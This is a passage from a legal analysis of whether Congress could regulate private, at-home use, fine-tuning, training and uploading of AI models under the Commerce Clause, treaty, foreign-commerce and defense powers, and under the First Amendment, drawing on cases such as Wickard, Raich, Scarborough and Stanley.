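The result depends on the number of users, the share of them who would otherwise pay, and the price. The table keeps the price at $240 a year and varies the other two. All the inputs are hypothetical.

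| Group | Users | Share who would otherwise pay | Lost subscriptions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All home users, each replacing a subscription | 2 million | 100% | $480 million |
| All home users, most of whom would use a free chatbot instead | 2 million | 10% | $48 million |
| Home use becomes common | 10 million | 25% | $600 million |
| Only people who fine-tune privately (case 2) | 100,000 | 25% | $6 million |
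| Only people who train small models from scratch (case 3) | 20,000 | 1% | $48,000 |

The share of home users who would otherwise pay is probably the weakest input. Many people run models at home because they want privacy, enjoy tinkering or refuse to pay for a subscription. A company loses no subscription fee when someone runs a model at home instead of using its free service.

The record in *Wickard* was much better. The parties agreed on the figures, which showed that the amount of wheat used on farms varied by more than 20 percent of average production. The $480 million would be 20 percent of the subscription market only if that market were worth $2.4 billion a year, or ten million subscribers at $20 a month. The real market is almost certainly larger. The comparison is rough because the wheat figure measured how much home use varied, not how many sales it replaced. The $480 million would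 be about 4.6 percent of the $10.5 billion that Americans spent on marijuana in 2000.

Until someone measures the market as well as the users, a count of home users can't show whether together they substantially affect that market. Justice O'Connor, dissenting in Gonzales v. Raich, found the same defect in the government's count of California's medical marijuana users.

Congress's purpose also matters. Lost wheat sales were a problem in 1942 because Congress was trying to raise the price of wheat. It has no policy of keeping chatbot subscriptions expensive, so $480 million in lost subscriptions would not frustrate any federal program. Spending on hardware could also offset most of that loss. If one in ten of the two million home users bought a $2,000 graphics card, they would spend $400 million. The government could reply that moving that much spending from software to chips is itself an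 effect on interstate commerce. That is probably enough under *Raich*, but it would hardly show that Congress needed to restrict home use.

Under the rational basis test, the government would not have to prove any of these numbers. It would be enough that a reasonable legislator could believe something like the $480 million figure. McGoldrick, who wants judges to look for an actual substantial effect, suggests that the test may be a little stricter here than in due process cases, where a law needs only some conceivable connection to some conceivably legitimate purpose. Under the commerce power, the law must be connected to one fixed purpose, the regulation of interstate commerce. But he acknowledges that the Supreme Court has never said the test is stricter here.

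The numbers would matter more if a court decided that running a language model involved free speech. Stevens named free speech as a special concern that may require particular findings, so Congress might then need evidence about home use before it legislated.

### Which acts would a court add together?

The table shows why both sides would disagree about how to define the class of activities. Depending on the definition, the same hobbyist training a tiny model belongs to a group that costs companies $48,000 or $480 million a year.

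The government could describe the class as private computing, meaning everything people do on their own computers. Private computing has an enormous total effect on commerce, but nearly all of that effect comes from games, films and office work. The government would then be defending a power to regulate any use of any computer, which is the kind of limitless theory that failed in *Lopez*. The class would also not fit an AI statute, because Stevens took the class in *Raich* from what Congress had regulated, and no plausible AI law would regulate ordinary computer uses such as spreadsheets.

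A class covering the use of open models would serve the government much better. It includes Airbnb, DoorDash and many other companies that build on open weights, so its effect on interstate commerce is easy to show. A home user could object that they have no customers and never connect to the internet. The patients in *Raich* similarly tried to separate themselves from drug dealers, and Stevens refused to let them. He would probably have rejected the home user's objection too if Congress regulated the use of open models generally.

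Congress may instead target the conduct that worries it most, such as modifying a model with dangerous abilities so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Few people do this at home, and the subscriptions they don't buy are worth very little. The main concern is the harm someone might do with the modified model, but a Commerce Clause claim based on later crimes conflicts with *Morrison*. As a stand-alone law, the narrow rule is therefore harder to defend under the Commerce Clause than the broad one, even though it would burden fewer people and be easier to justify as policy. O'Connor warned of this problem in her dissent, reprinted by Justia, writing that *Raich* gives Congress "a perverse incentive to legislate broadly".

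AI users could look for an objective marker that defines a narrower class, as O'Connor's dissent in *Raich* would have done by separating medical from recreational drug use. If it passed, the FRONTIER Act would attach most of its duties to making a model available to someone else. A home user could cite that line as evidence that Congress considers private use different.

Thomas's approach in *Raich* would help AI users less than it helped the patients. He argued that Congress could not regulate people merely for belonging to a large class if they formed a "distinct and separable subclass" that did not undermine the interstate ban. California's medical users had doctors' recommendations, and some had identity cards to show the police, but nobody certifies that a model on a home computer has stayed there. Thomas would still object that running the model is not commerce, but his subclass argument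 depends on supervision that home computing lacks.

He also pointed out, in the opinion on Justia, that Congress had told courts to keep the rest of the drug law in force if one application of it was invalid. A court could therefore exempt the patients without damaging the larger statute. An AI law would probably contain a similar clause, and a home user could ask for the same exemption. Under the majority opinion, though, the clause makes no difference, because judges may not exempt individual instances of a class of activity that Congress can regulate.

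### Would exempting homes undercut a federal scheme?

Oakland patients could keep up to three pounds of marijuana, about 3,000 joints by the estimate Stevens used, and had to grow more when it ran out. A private fine-tune has no such limit, because one upload can supply everyone who wants it, and nobody can recall the copies.

The government's best argument for regulating fine-tuning before anything leaves the house is that one leak out of 100,000 private fine-tunes could matter a great deal, even if the rest stayed on their owners' disks. This differs somewhat from the argument in *Wickard*, which relied on the total effect of many farmers who were each insignificant alone. O'Connor accepted in *Raich* that Congress "sometimes needs to enact a zero tolerance regime" for small quantities of a commodity. A model that could help build a cyberweapon would be a stronger example than marijuana.

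Leaks can also happen offline. Stevens assumed that an exemption for personal use would in practice cover use by friends, neighbors and relatives. A person who copies a fine-tuned adapter to a memory stick and gives it to a neighbor has moved partway from private fine-tuning to distribution without using any interstate channel.

There are good answers to the diversion argument. Rising prices drew wheat and marijuana toward the market, but a hobbyist earns nothing by releasing a free model. People do release models for reputation, out of conviction or by accident, and tens of thousands of exposed Ollama installations show that accidents are common. Still, most private fine-tunes would interest nobody else. More than 100,000 models based on Qwen are already online, so one more would rarely change anything.

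Congress could punish only the uploading of weights, but *Raich* suggests that it could ban fine-tuning too. Selling marijuana was already a crime, and Congress could still ban growing it. A court that demanded a closer fit between the rule and its purpose would ask why a ban on uploading was not enough. The government would answer that by the time it discovered an upload, copies would already have spread widely. That answer is more convincing for weights than for marijuana, because officers can seize a shipment of drugs.

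This helps the government only if a leak would undercut federal law, and at the moment there is almost none for it to undercut. Scalia stressed that Congress has this additional power only "in conjunction with congressional regulation of an interstate market". He thought the connection between the school-gun ban and the federal licensing of gun dealers was close to nonexistent, even though both concerned guns. A ban on home fine-tuning would be in a similar position today. The Take It Down Act might support a rule against making intimate images with a private model, but it could not support a rule about models in general.

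Passing the FRONTIER Act would give the government only limited help in justifying regulation of home use. The Act's reporting, audit and registration duties fall on companies and would work equally well whatever hobbyists did. But private copies could undercut its power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, so Congress would have a reasonable case for extending that power to people who had already downloaded the weights.

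A licensing law would provide a much stronger basis. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes "approval regulation", under which developers would need government permission to train a model, release its weights or offer access to it over the internet. It compares this to the federal systems for approving aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. The paper considers free speech, administrative law, due process and equal protection as possible grounds for a lawsuit, but has no section on the commerce power. That omission is reasonable for rules on companies, but extending approval to homes would make the commerce power a serious issue.

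Under such a law, the government would presumably approve a model because tests showed that its safeguards worked. Someone who removed the safeguards at home would have a model the government had not approved. Recent experience suggests removing safeguards can cost a few thousand dollars or less. If the law exempted people who did this at home, Congress could rationally believe that the exemption left a "gaping hole" in the approval system, as Stevens said of marijuana.

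The same law would give the government a weaker case against offline use of an approved, unmodified model, because the user would be doing what the license allowed. The government could more easily justify a ban on running models that were never approved, including foreign ones. The case against training a small model from scratch falls in between. Such a model might be far too weak to pose the danger Congress had in mind, but Stevens accepted that Congress need not legislate with "scientific exactitude". Congress could say that officials cannot tell harmless from dangerous home training without inspecting the computer. That argument would be weaker if Congress exempted companies' small models, as it probably would.

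Congress could go furthest by banning certain models altogether. Stevens called a ban on possessing or making an article of commerce a common way to regulate trade in it, citing federal bans on possessing eagles, biological weapons, nuclear material, some plastic explosives and contraband cigarettes. If Congress outlawed a model with comparable dangers and tried to remove it from the market, home copies would be in much the same legal position as Monson's plants. The argument would work even if the Court limited *Raich* to contraband.

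O'Connor feared that Congress would write broad schemes merely to reach local activity, but Stevens thought political checks would generally prevent this. An AI licensing law would have obvious purposes besides controlling hobbyists, so a challenger would find it hard to argue that the whole law was written merely to reach them. A one-page scheme attached to a ban on home fine-tuning would be more vulnerable to that argument.

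### Does the effect run through the market or through crime?

Most people who want to restrict private fine-tuning worry about attacks rather than lost subscriptions. The government might therefore prefer to argue that unsafe models lead to cybercrime, which damages the national economy.

That argument has several steps. Someone fine-tunes a model at home, and it stops refusing harmful requests. The owner, or someone who gets a copy, uses it to plan an attack. The attack succeeds, and businesses in other states lose money. In *Lopez*, Rehnquist rejected a similar chain from guns to violence to economic harm. The diversion argument in *Raich* was shorter, since marijuana grown at home might enter the market Congress was trying to eliminate.

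A larger harm would not necessarily make a stronger case for federal power. An attack that did $1 billion in damage would cost more than twice as much as the lost subscriptions in the illustrative sum, but the subscriptions may be the better legal argument because their loss results from economic activity that replaces a market product. In *Morrison*, the Court refused to let Congress regulate noneconomic violent crime based on its total economic cost, however well documented.

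The government could answer that hacking is often nonviolent and economic. Criminals steal data to sell it and lock up computers to demand ransom, which resembles loan sharking more than assault. This fairly distinguishes cybercrime from the crimes in *Morrison*, but the rule would apply to fine-tuning, not extortion. Perez was himself a loan shark, while a person who removes a model's safeguards may want to write a violent novel, test their own network or see whether it can be done.

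Later opinions also suggest that danger alone does not give Congress power. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court read the federal ban on chemical weapons narrowly to exclude an ordinary local poisoning. Chief Justice Roberts stressed in a separate 2013 opinion that the federal government has no general police power. Rosman and colleagues cite both as evidence that the Court has retreated from *Raich*, but they show less than that, because *Bond* was decided on the wording of a statute and Roberts was writing only for himself. Still, both would make it harder to defend a ban on the ground that some private models are dangerous.

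Congress can avoid much of the problem by regulating models as products, as it did with drugs, even if its motive is safety. It could then justify a law that licensed models, limited their distribution and had no exemption for home use by pointing to the market in models. If it only made removing safeguards at home a crime, it would have to justify the law by what people might do afterwards.

### Could Congress make people register hardware or keep safeguards?

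Congress might impose duties rather than a ban, such as requiring people to register powerful graphics cards or to keep a model's safeguards in place. In *Sebelius*, the Court held that Congress may not use the commerce power to force people into a market, so whether such duties are valid would depend on what triggers them.

Congress could require sellers to record who buys a powerful card, because a sale is commerce. It could probably also require people to register before they train a model above a certain size, if the rule were part of a national scheme. Someone who starts a training run is already doing what Congress would regulate, as Filburn was when he sowed his wheat.

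A duty to register every powerful graphics card already in American homes would be harder to defend. Many owners bought theirs to play games and have never run an AI model, so the government would have to argue that they might do so one day. Roberts rejected that kind of argument about the uninsured, most of whom would eventually need medical care, writing that the Commerce Clause is "not a general license to regulate an individual from cradle to ...".

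The government could reply that owning a graphics card is itself an activity, much as the Eleventh Circuit treated the ownership of corporations in the shell-company case. But a gamer's card is a household possession, so the government would do better to rely on *Raich*, which allowed Congress to regulate possession when necessary to control a market. It would then have to explain why a national AI law could not work without a list of people who own gaming cards.

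A rule against removing safeguards forbids an act rather than compelling one, so *Sebelius* is no obstacle, though the government would still need to show that the act was within its power. A duty to install monitoring software is closer to the insurance mandate that *Sebelius* held exceeded the commerce power, especially if the owner has to buy the software. But if the duty applied only to people who chose to run a model, anyone could avoid it by not running one, whereas the uninsured had no comparable way to avoid the insurance mandate.

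A duty to update a model's safeguards would be harder to justify for someone who downloaded the model years ago and has not run it since, because it would require that person to act after years of doing nothing with it. Congress could more safely forbid them to run the old version or, if it had banned the model nationally, to keep it at all.

### The likely results

The table assumes that Congress restricts each activity directly, and that the government relies on the market for models and not on later crimes. The "licensing law" column also assumes a comprehensive law that leaves the national AI market lawful. The table does not cover individual rights.

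| Case | *Raich* as it stands, stand-alone rule | *Raich* as it stands, rule within a licensing law | *Raich* confined to schemes that suppress a market | O'Connor and Thomas dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline use of a downloaded model | Doubtful | Probably valid, but weaker for an approved and unmodified model | Probably invalid, unless Congress has banned the model outright | Probably invalid |
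| 2. A private fine-tune, never shared | Doubtful | Probably valid, especially if it removes required safeguards | Probably invalid, unless Congress has banned that type of model outright | O'Connor: possibly valid with evidence of leaks. Thomas: probably invalid |
| 3. A small model trained from scratch | Probably invalid | Uncertain | Probably invalid, unless Congress has banned that type of model outright | Probably invalid |
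| 4. A fine-tune uploaded for others | Valid | Valid | Valid | O'Connor: valid. Thomas: probably valid |

The results for uploads (case 4) are the firmest, because Congress can regulate the use of an interstate channel without relying on aggregation. Only Thomas's position is in doubt, since he defines commerce as trade and the transport that goes with it, and someone who uploads a free model is not trading.

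The conclusion that Congress could forbid home copies of a model it had validly banned nationwide is also fairly firm. The majority opinion in *Raich* and the contraband reading both support it. The other "probably valid" entries are less secure. Lower courts would have to follow *Raich*, but no court has applied it to software, and a judge who disliked the result could distinguish a file from a crop because using a file doesn't consume it.

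O'Connor's reasoning in dissent would protect AI users somewhat less than the patients, whose marijuana and growing supplies had never been in the stream of commerce. Someone who runs a downloaded model got the weights from a distributor and bought a computer with chips made elsewhere. Someone who trains a model from scratch made the weights at home, though, and is the least likely of the four to be using the model in place of something on the market.

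## Could Congress use something other than aggregation?

Congress could use other approaches, but most work better against companies that supply models and chips than against people who use them at home. The exception is the jurisdictional element, a link to interstate commerce that prosecutors prove in each case. Courts have let Congress punish possession at home based on a very weak link, but some judges now want to stop allowing this.

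### One trip across a state line

In August 1973, officers with a drug warrant searched a Virginia home and took four guns from the bedroom. The owner, Scarborough, had pleaded guilty to a drug felony the year before, and a 1968 law barred felons from possessing guns "in commerce or affecting commerce". Prosecutors showed that each gun had come to Virginia from another state or country, but they could not show that any of them had crossed a state line after his conviction.

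In *Scarborough v. United States* (1977), Scarborough argued that the gun possession itself needed a present connection with commerce. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to one. Justice Thurgood Marshall concluded that Congress had wanted only a "minimal nexus", so it was enough that the gun had once crossed a state line. Klein (2026) points out in *Right Diagnosis, Wrong Cure* that nearly all guns have done so, which makes the law work like a complete ban on gun possession by felons.

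In *Scarborough*, Marshall decided what Congress meant without deciding whether the Constitution allowed it. Appeals courts in every circuit have nevertheless upheld the current version of the law, some reluctantly. In a 2006 case about a similar ban on body armor, Judge Michael McConnell saw "considerable tension" between *Scarborough* and later decisions but thought he had to follow the earlier case. Justice Thomas quoted him in *Hemani*, the Supreme Court's 2026 decision on guns and marijuana users.

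The doubts are strongest in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Klein cites opinions by Judges James Ho and Don Willett arguing that the felon ban cannot survive *Lopez*. Three colleagues joined at least one of those opinions. Judge Cory Wilson joined Willett in a similar opinion in March 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Felon Gun Possession Bans, the Commerce Clause, and the Second Amendment* (2026). Six of the court's seventeen active judges have now written or joined such opinions.

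On July 20, the full Fifth Circuit voted to rehear *United States v. Squire* (2026) under the Commerce Clause. New Orleans police investigating a street shooting had found a pistol in Curtis Squire's home. Tests showed that it wasn't the gun fired in the shooting, but Squire had a heroin conviction and got more than four years in federal prison for possessing the pistol, according to Reason's *How a street brawl led to a 5th Circuit case* (2026). Judge Stephen Higginson dissented from the vote to rehear the case, asking whether the government would also lose its bans on possessing explosives and biological weapons.

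The court has not yet ruled. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Fifth Circuit to Go En Banc to Review Constitutionality of 922(g)(1)* (2026) says the Supreme Court is unlikely to adopt Squire's view soon, because no other justice joined Thomas in *Hemani*. But a win for Squire would contradict every other appeals court, giving the justices a strong reason to take the case.

The challengers in the Fifth Circuit case *Temple Gun Club v. Blanche* (2026) look more like home fine-tuners. They are law-abiding gun owners who want to modify their weapons within Texas in ways that the 1986 machine-gun ban forbids. In November, the judges voted 9–8 against sending the case straight to the full court. Judge Andrew Oldham, dissenting, reasoned that if a jurisdictional element matters, the machine-gun ban, which has none, is harder to defend than the felon ban.

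Klein, a former Justice Department lawyer, agrees with the doubters that the government can't defend the felon ban by adding up the cost of crime. She defends it as part of federal regulation of the gun market. Other provisions prohibit sales to felons, and the possession ban reduces felons' demand for guns. On her reading of *Raich*, the ban did not need a jurisdictional element. Her argument would do little to justify a stand-alone rule on AI models, because Congress has no similar rules on the supply of models for it to support.

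### Convictions based on film and disks

Federal law punishes possession of child-abuse images if the images crossed a state line, or if someone made them with materials that did. The link through materials is weaker than the one in *Scarborough*, because the images themselves may never have left the house.

In the Third Circuit's *United States v. Rodia* (1999), the link was Polaroid film, which nobody had ever made in New Jersey. The court thought that requiring such a link excluded almost no one, since nearly every photographer uses film, cameras or chemicals from elsewhere. It instead upheld the law by analogy to Filburn's wheat. Other courts accepted the link as enough, as the Fifth Circuit noted when it compared the two approaches. In 2011 the Fifth Circuit affirmed the convictions of a man who had saved images on a compact disc made in Taiwan.

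In 2004 the Eleventh Circuit reversed James Maxwell's conviction for possessing child pornography because prosecutors had shown that the disks crossed state lines but not that the images did. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Raich*. In *United States v. Maxwell* (2006), the Eleventh Circuit concluded that the aggregation principle let Congress regulate all possession of child pornography within a state, whether or not the equipment had traveled across state lines.

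The equipment theory has limits. In October 2025 the Eighth Circuit held that a man who solicited a minor while sitting in a car did not affect interstate commerce just because the car came from another state, according to *Eighth Circuit Affirms Acquittal* (2025). That ruling may not help someone who trains a model at home, because the car was only where the crime happened, while a graphics card does the training, much as the film recorded Rodia's pictures.

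### Applying the link to weights and chips

Congress could write a similar link into a law on AI models. The wording would determine which home users it covered.

| What prosecutors would have to prove | 1. Offline use of a downloaded model | 2. A private fine-tune | 3. A small model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself crossed a state line | Covered if the file came from a server in another state | Probably covered on the same condition, since most of the file came from there | Not covered |
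| The owner got the model, or the model it was built on, over the internet | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Someone made or ran the model with equipment that crossed a state line | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The first version could be hard to prove, because a user in Virginia may download a model from a server in Virginia. In *United States v. Schaefer* (2007), the Tenth Circuit reversed a conviction because prosecutors had shown that the defendant got images over the internet, but not that the images came from another state. Congress amended the statute the next year so that using the internet was enough.

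The first two versions do not cover a model trained from scratch at home, but the third does. Most of Nvidia's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, and few if any home computers contain only parts made in one state.

The third version is also the hardest to defend. It would allow Congress to regulate anything people make at home with an imported tool, including meals. The courts that accepted a link through equipment were dealing with images that Congress was trying to eliminate everywhere, while most AI models are lawful. A judge could also follow *Rodia* and treat the link as meaningless, which would leave the government relying on aggregation again.

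The second version is much more promising for the government. Under current precedent, a judge would probably uphold a stand-alone ban on running or fine-tuning certain models if prosecutors had to prove an interstate download. Without that requirement, the ban would be doubtful. A ruling for Squire could change this in three states. Individual rights could still defeat the ban. For example, the Seventh Circuit held in August 2026 that the First Amendment protects home possession of some AI-generated images, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*.

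### Regulating the suppliers

Congress has far less to prove when it regulates the companies that supply models and computing. The Congressional Research Service's *Crime, the Commerce Clause, and the Internet* (2025) describes the internet as both a channel and an instrumentality of interstate commerce. Congress may forbid harmful uses of it even when the effects are mainly within one state, a rule the Eleventh Circuit repeated in *United States v. Harold Franklin Walters*.

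Congress could therefore order hosting sites to remove certain models or to keep records of who downloads them. It could make cloud companies identify customers who rent enough computing power to fine-tune a large model. It could also put duties on chip sellers, as the gun-kit rule does on kit sellers. These rules would apply to businesses when they sell or transmit something, so the government would not have to add up the effects of what people do at home.

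Congress could follow the TikTok law of 2024, which barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining the app while its Chinese parent company controlled it, but set no penalty for using it. The Supreme Court upheld the law against a free speech challenge in January 2025.

That approach would work less well for AI models. A social media app depends on the company's servers and needs updates, so cutting off its suppliers eventually stops people from using it. A downloaded model needs neither, so someone who already has a copy of Qwen could go on running and fine-tuning it (cases 1 and 2) for as long as the computer lasted. The copy would work as well as it did before, though newer models would surpass it.

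Rules on suppliers would do even less about a small model trained from scratch (case 3), since millions of people already own a graphics card that can train one. They would work best against uploads (case 4), because the hosting site can refuse the file, but the uploader could still turn to a foreign site or a file-sharing network.

### Foreign models and emergency powers

Many of the most popular open models are Chinese, so Congress could also use its power over foreign commerce. In 1973 the Supreme Court let Congress ban imports of obscene films even when they were only for private use, although it had held in 1969 that a state could not punish people for possessing such films at home.

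A similar ban on importing weights might not cover most home users. An American who downloads a Chinese model usually gets it from Hugging Face, an American company, and may never deal with anyone abroad. If anyone imported the file, it was probably the developer or the hosting site.

Congress's power may extend beyond the moment of import. In *United States v. Clay* (2025), the Third Circuit upheld the conviction of an American who had abused his adopted daughter while living in Haiti. The court relied partly on Congress's power over the channels of foreign commerce. The government could argue by analogy that Congress may regulate what happens after a file crosses the border. But someone fine-tuning a Chinese model in Ohio has a much weaker connection to foreign commerce than an American living abroad.

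The President might be able to act without a new law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a President who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block dealings in property in which a foreign person has an interest. These dealings include "holding" and "use", so the act could in principle cover a Chinese model on a home computer if the developer's license or copyright counts as an interest.

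In practice, officials have been more cautious. In 2024 the Commerce Department used powers based on this act to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. People who already had the software could keep using it without penalty.

The act also exempts "information or informational materials", an exemption Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994. The President may not use the act to restrict their import or export "directly or indirectly", whatever their format and whether or not they are sold. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds.

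It is unsettled whether model weights qualify for the exemption. The case for including them is that a weights file is data, people share it freely, and it contains patterns learned from a huge amount of text. The government would answer that people download it to use as a tool, not to read. The Treasury's sanctions rules generally limit the exemption to material that already exists in finished form. A released model would meet that condition, but a custom model ordered from a Chinese company would not.

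The closest precedents come from President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. Two federal judges blocked it, partly because it would have indirectly restricted the videos and other material that Americans exchanged with people abroad. The rulings protected what users posted, not the app's code, so they don't settle the status of weights.

The government could also argue that the exemption covers only imports and exports, not the use of a file already in the country. A home user would have a good reply, because the exemption includes the word "indirectly" and a ban on use would indirectly restrict imports, since few people would import a model that nobody could lawfully run.

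The exemption limits the President but not Congress, which could ban certain foreign models by statute. Neither a presidential nor a statutory ban on foreign models would cover open models made in the United States or a small model that a hobbyist trained from scratch.

### Could a treaty give Congress more power?

A treaty can support a federal law that Congress could not otherwise pass. Early in the twentieth century, federal judges struck down a law protecting migratory birds because none of Congress's listed powers supported it. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued the federal game warden who enforced the new law. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for a 7–2 majority that if the treaty was valid, the law was valid too, as a necessary and proper means of carrying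 it out.

If the United States joined a treaty to control dangerous AI models, including private copies, Congress could rely on *Holland* to regulate all four cases. No treaty in force requires the United States to control such models, and two-thirds of the senators present would have to approve a new one.

A criminal case shows how the current Court might respond. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her friend pregnant. She spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, which gave the friend a minor burn on one thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. They dropped their Commerce Clause argument in the trial court, so the parties argued mainly about the treaty power.

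In *Bond v. United States* (2014), Chief Justice Roberts avoided deciding whether *Holland* was right. He held that Congress must speak clearly before courts will read a statute to cover purely local crimes that states normally handle. The chemical weapons law did not clearly cover Bond's amateur poisoning, so her conviction could not stand.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito thought the chemical weapons law plainly covered Bond and would have held that Congress lacked the power to apply it to her. Scalia and Thomas also rejected Holmes's reasoning in *Missouri v. Holland*. Thomas and Alito are still on the Court, so a treaty would be a less secure basis for regulating home computers than *Holland* alone suggests.

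The clear-statement requirement matters whichever power Congress uses. In 1971, the U.S. Supreme Court applied a similar rule to the gun law later at issue in *Scarborough*, refusing to read it as punishing possession with no link to commerce. Because the FRONTIER Act is ambiguous, a court applying this rule would be reluctant to treat a hobbyist as the "developer" of a fine-tuned model. Congress could remove that protection with one sentence stating that the law covers private copies.

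*Bond* does not seem to have weakened the jurisdictional element. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that *Bond* left the equipment cases intact. In *United States v. Daily* (5th Cir. 2026), another defendant still relied on *Bond* to argue that the government must prove more than that the item used in a crime once moved in interstate commerce.

### Defense powers

The Constitution also lets Congress declare war and raise and support armies. The Defense Production Act, which rests partly on these powers, lets the President require companies and individuals to supply information about the industries that national defense depends on. President Biden used it to require reports on the largest AI models. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically.

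A duty to report is much easier to justify than a ban, but a hobbyist's private model is not obviously part of the nation's defense industry. The act might be more useful for collecting information from chip makers and hosting sites. Their reports could supply some of the missing evidence about home use, which the government would need if the Supreme Court made the test in *Raich* stricter.

National security does not automatically justify regulating civilians in peacetime. In *Woods v. Miller*, the Supreme Court upheld rent control because the war had caused the housing shortage, but it warned that the war power could absorb all of Congress's other powers if Congress could use it to treat every lasting effect of war. Congress would need more than a claim that AI is important to national security to support a general licensing rule for home computers.

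Congress has gone much further with nuclear technology. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody may build, possess or use a nuclear reactor without a license, even at home. The act also restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, including information that private people work out for themselves. In 1979 the government used it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether it could restrict privately developed information.

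The nuclear rules are the best precedent for using defense powers against private AI models, but they apply to a narrow set of weapons and materials. If a downloaded model could give its owner detailed help building a nuclear weapon, Congress would have a strong argument for banning home copies (case 1) and private fine-tunes that removed its safeguards (case 2). It would have almost no argument for using the same power against an ordinary chatbot or a hobbyist's small model for sorting family photographs.

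## Which constitutional rights would limit such a rule?

Even if Congress has the power to regulate AI models at home, a rule could violate the First, Fourth or Fifth Amendment. The First Amendment could invalidate a ban, while the Fourth and Fifth would mostly make one harder to enforce, because they restrict searches of homes, compulsory registration and vaguely worded crimes.

### Are model weights speech?

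It is still unclear whether the First Amendment protects weights, as Vagle (2026) wrote in October in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights are mainly instructions to a machine, which distinguishes them from the encryption source code that judges protected in *Bernstein* and *Junger*. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but if that made the padlock speech, everything would count as speech about itself.

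Some people compare weights to scientific data, such as raw seismograph readings, which mean little to a reader but may still deserve protection. Rozenshtein answers that people use weights mainly to run a model, not to describe the world. Mark and Scher also conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

An essay on the legal site Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" themselves because they model expressive activity. Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, instead defends a model's outputs, arguing that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source and that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and set guardrails. A hobbyist who picks the examples for a private fine-tune (case 2) makes similar choices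 on a smaller scale.

Bartholdi bases the point about expressive choices on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court discussed how social media companies arrange users' posts. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* points out that almost every justice in that case doubted whether using AI tools, at least to arrange posts, counts as protected speech.

*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that a model's outputs are not speech because the model has no intentions, so the outputs get no protection and users have no right to receive them. The claim about users is weaker. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive political propaganda from abroad, and it relied on the readers' rights, not the senders'. But a person had written that propaganda, so the precedent does not settle whether users have a right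 to receive a model's outputs.

These positions are closer on private use than they first appear. Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on sharing weights may violate users' rights if it stops them from using the model, just as the government could not ban a video game by banning its code. He thought this exception would rarely matter because most people use models in the cloud, but someone who runs a model offline (case 1) needs the weights. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argues that the First Amendment limits government control over the use of open models as well as their publication.

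### How closely would a court look?

If a rule restricts speech, its validity depends largely on how strictly a court reviews it.

| Level of review | When courts use it | What the government must show | Possible AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The rule does not restrict speech | A reasonable connection to a legitimate goal | A limit on how much power a home computer draws |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule restricts speech only incidentally, or regardless of its content | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary | A ban on models trained above a computing threshold |
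| Strict scrutiny | The rule singles out speech because of its content | A compelling interest and the least restrictive effective means | A ban on models that will discuss a particular subject |

The government often wins under intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court used it in January 2025 to uphold the TikTok law, after assuming without deciding that the First Amendment applied. That June it used the same test to uphold a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages.

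A rule against removing a model's safeguards would be harder to classify. The safeguards determine which questions the model will answer, so a duty to keep them looks like a rule about content. The government would say it is concerned with what people can do with the answers, such as breaking into a bank's network. It could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, although the ban restricted speech because of its content. But the Court stressed that people could still say what they liked independently of those groups, and someone retraining a model alone at home is acting independently in that way.

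Licensing raises the separate problem of prior restraint, as it did with encryption software. The Court held in a 1965 film censorship case that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal and prove that the film is unprotected. Mark and Scher doubt that weights are speech, but they think that restrictions on releasing open models would be an administrative prior restraint. Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide what weights are.

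### Sharing a model and keeping one

A ban on uploading fine-tunes (case 4) restricts publication, which the First Amendment has traditionally protected. The government's reasons are also strongest for this ban, because nobody can take back the copies once they spread. A ban on private use doesn't restrict public debate, but it controls what people may read and write in their own homes.

The main precedent on private possession is *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Georgia convicted Robert Stanley of possessing obscene films that police found in his house. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, even though the First Amendment does not protect the sale of obscenity. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a state had "no business" dictating what people read or watch alone at home. The Court later refused to extend *Stanley* to selling, importing or transporting obscene material.

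Weights, like a reel of film, are of little use without a machine to run them. But the film in *Stanley* recorded something made for viewers, while weights produce new material when someone runs them. Marshall also wrote in a footnote that his ruling did not stop governments from punishing possession of drugs, guns or stolen goods. He added that there might be compelling reasons to forbid possession of some recorded material, and cited a law on information that could be used to injure the United States. If Congress banned models that could help build weapons, the government would rely heavily on that footnote.

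### The case of Steven Anderegg

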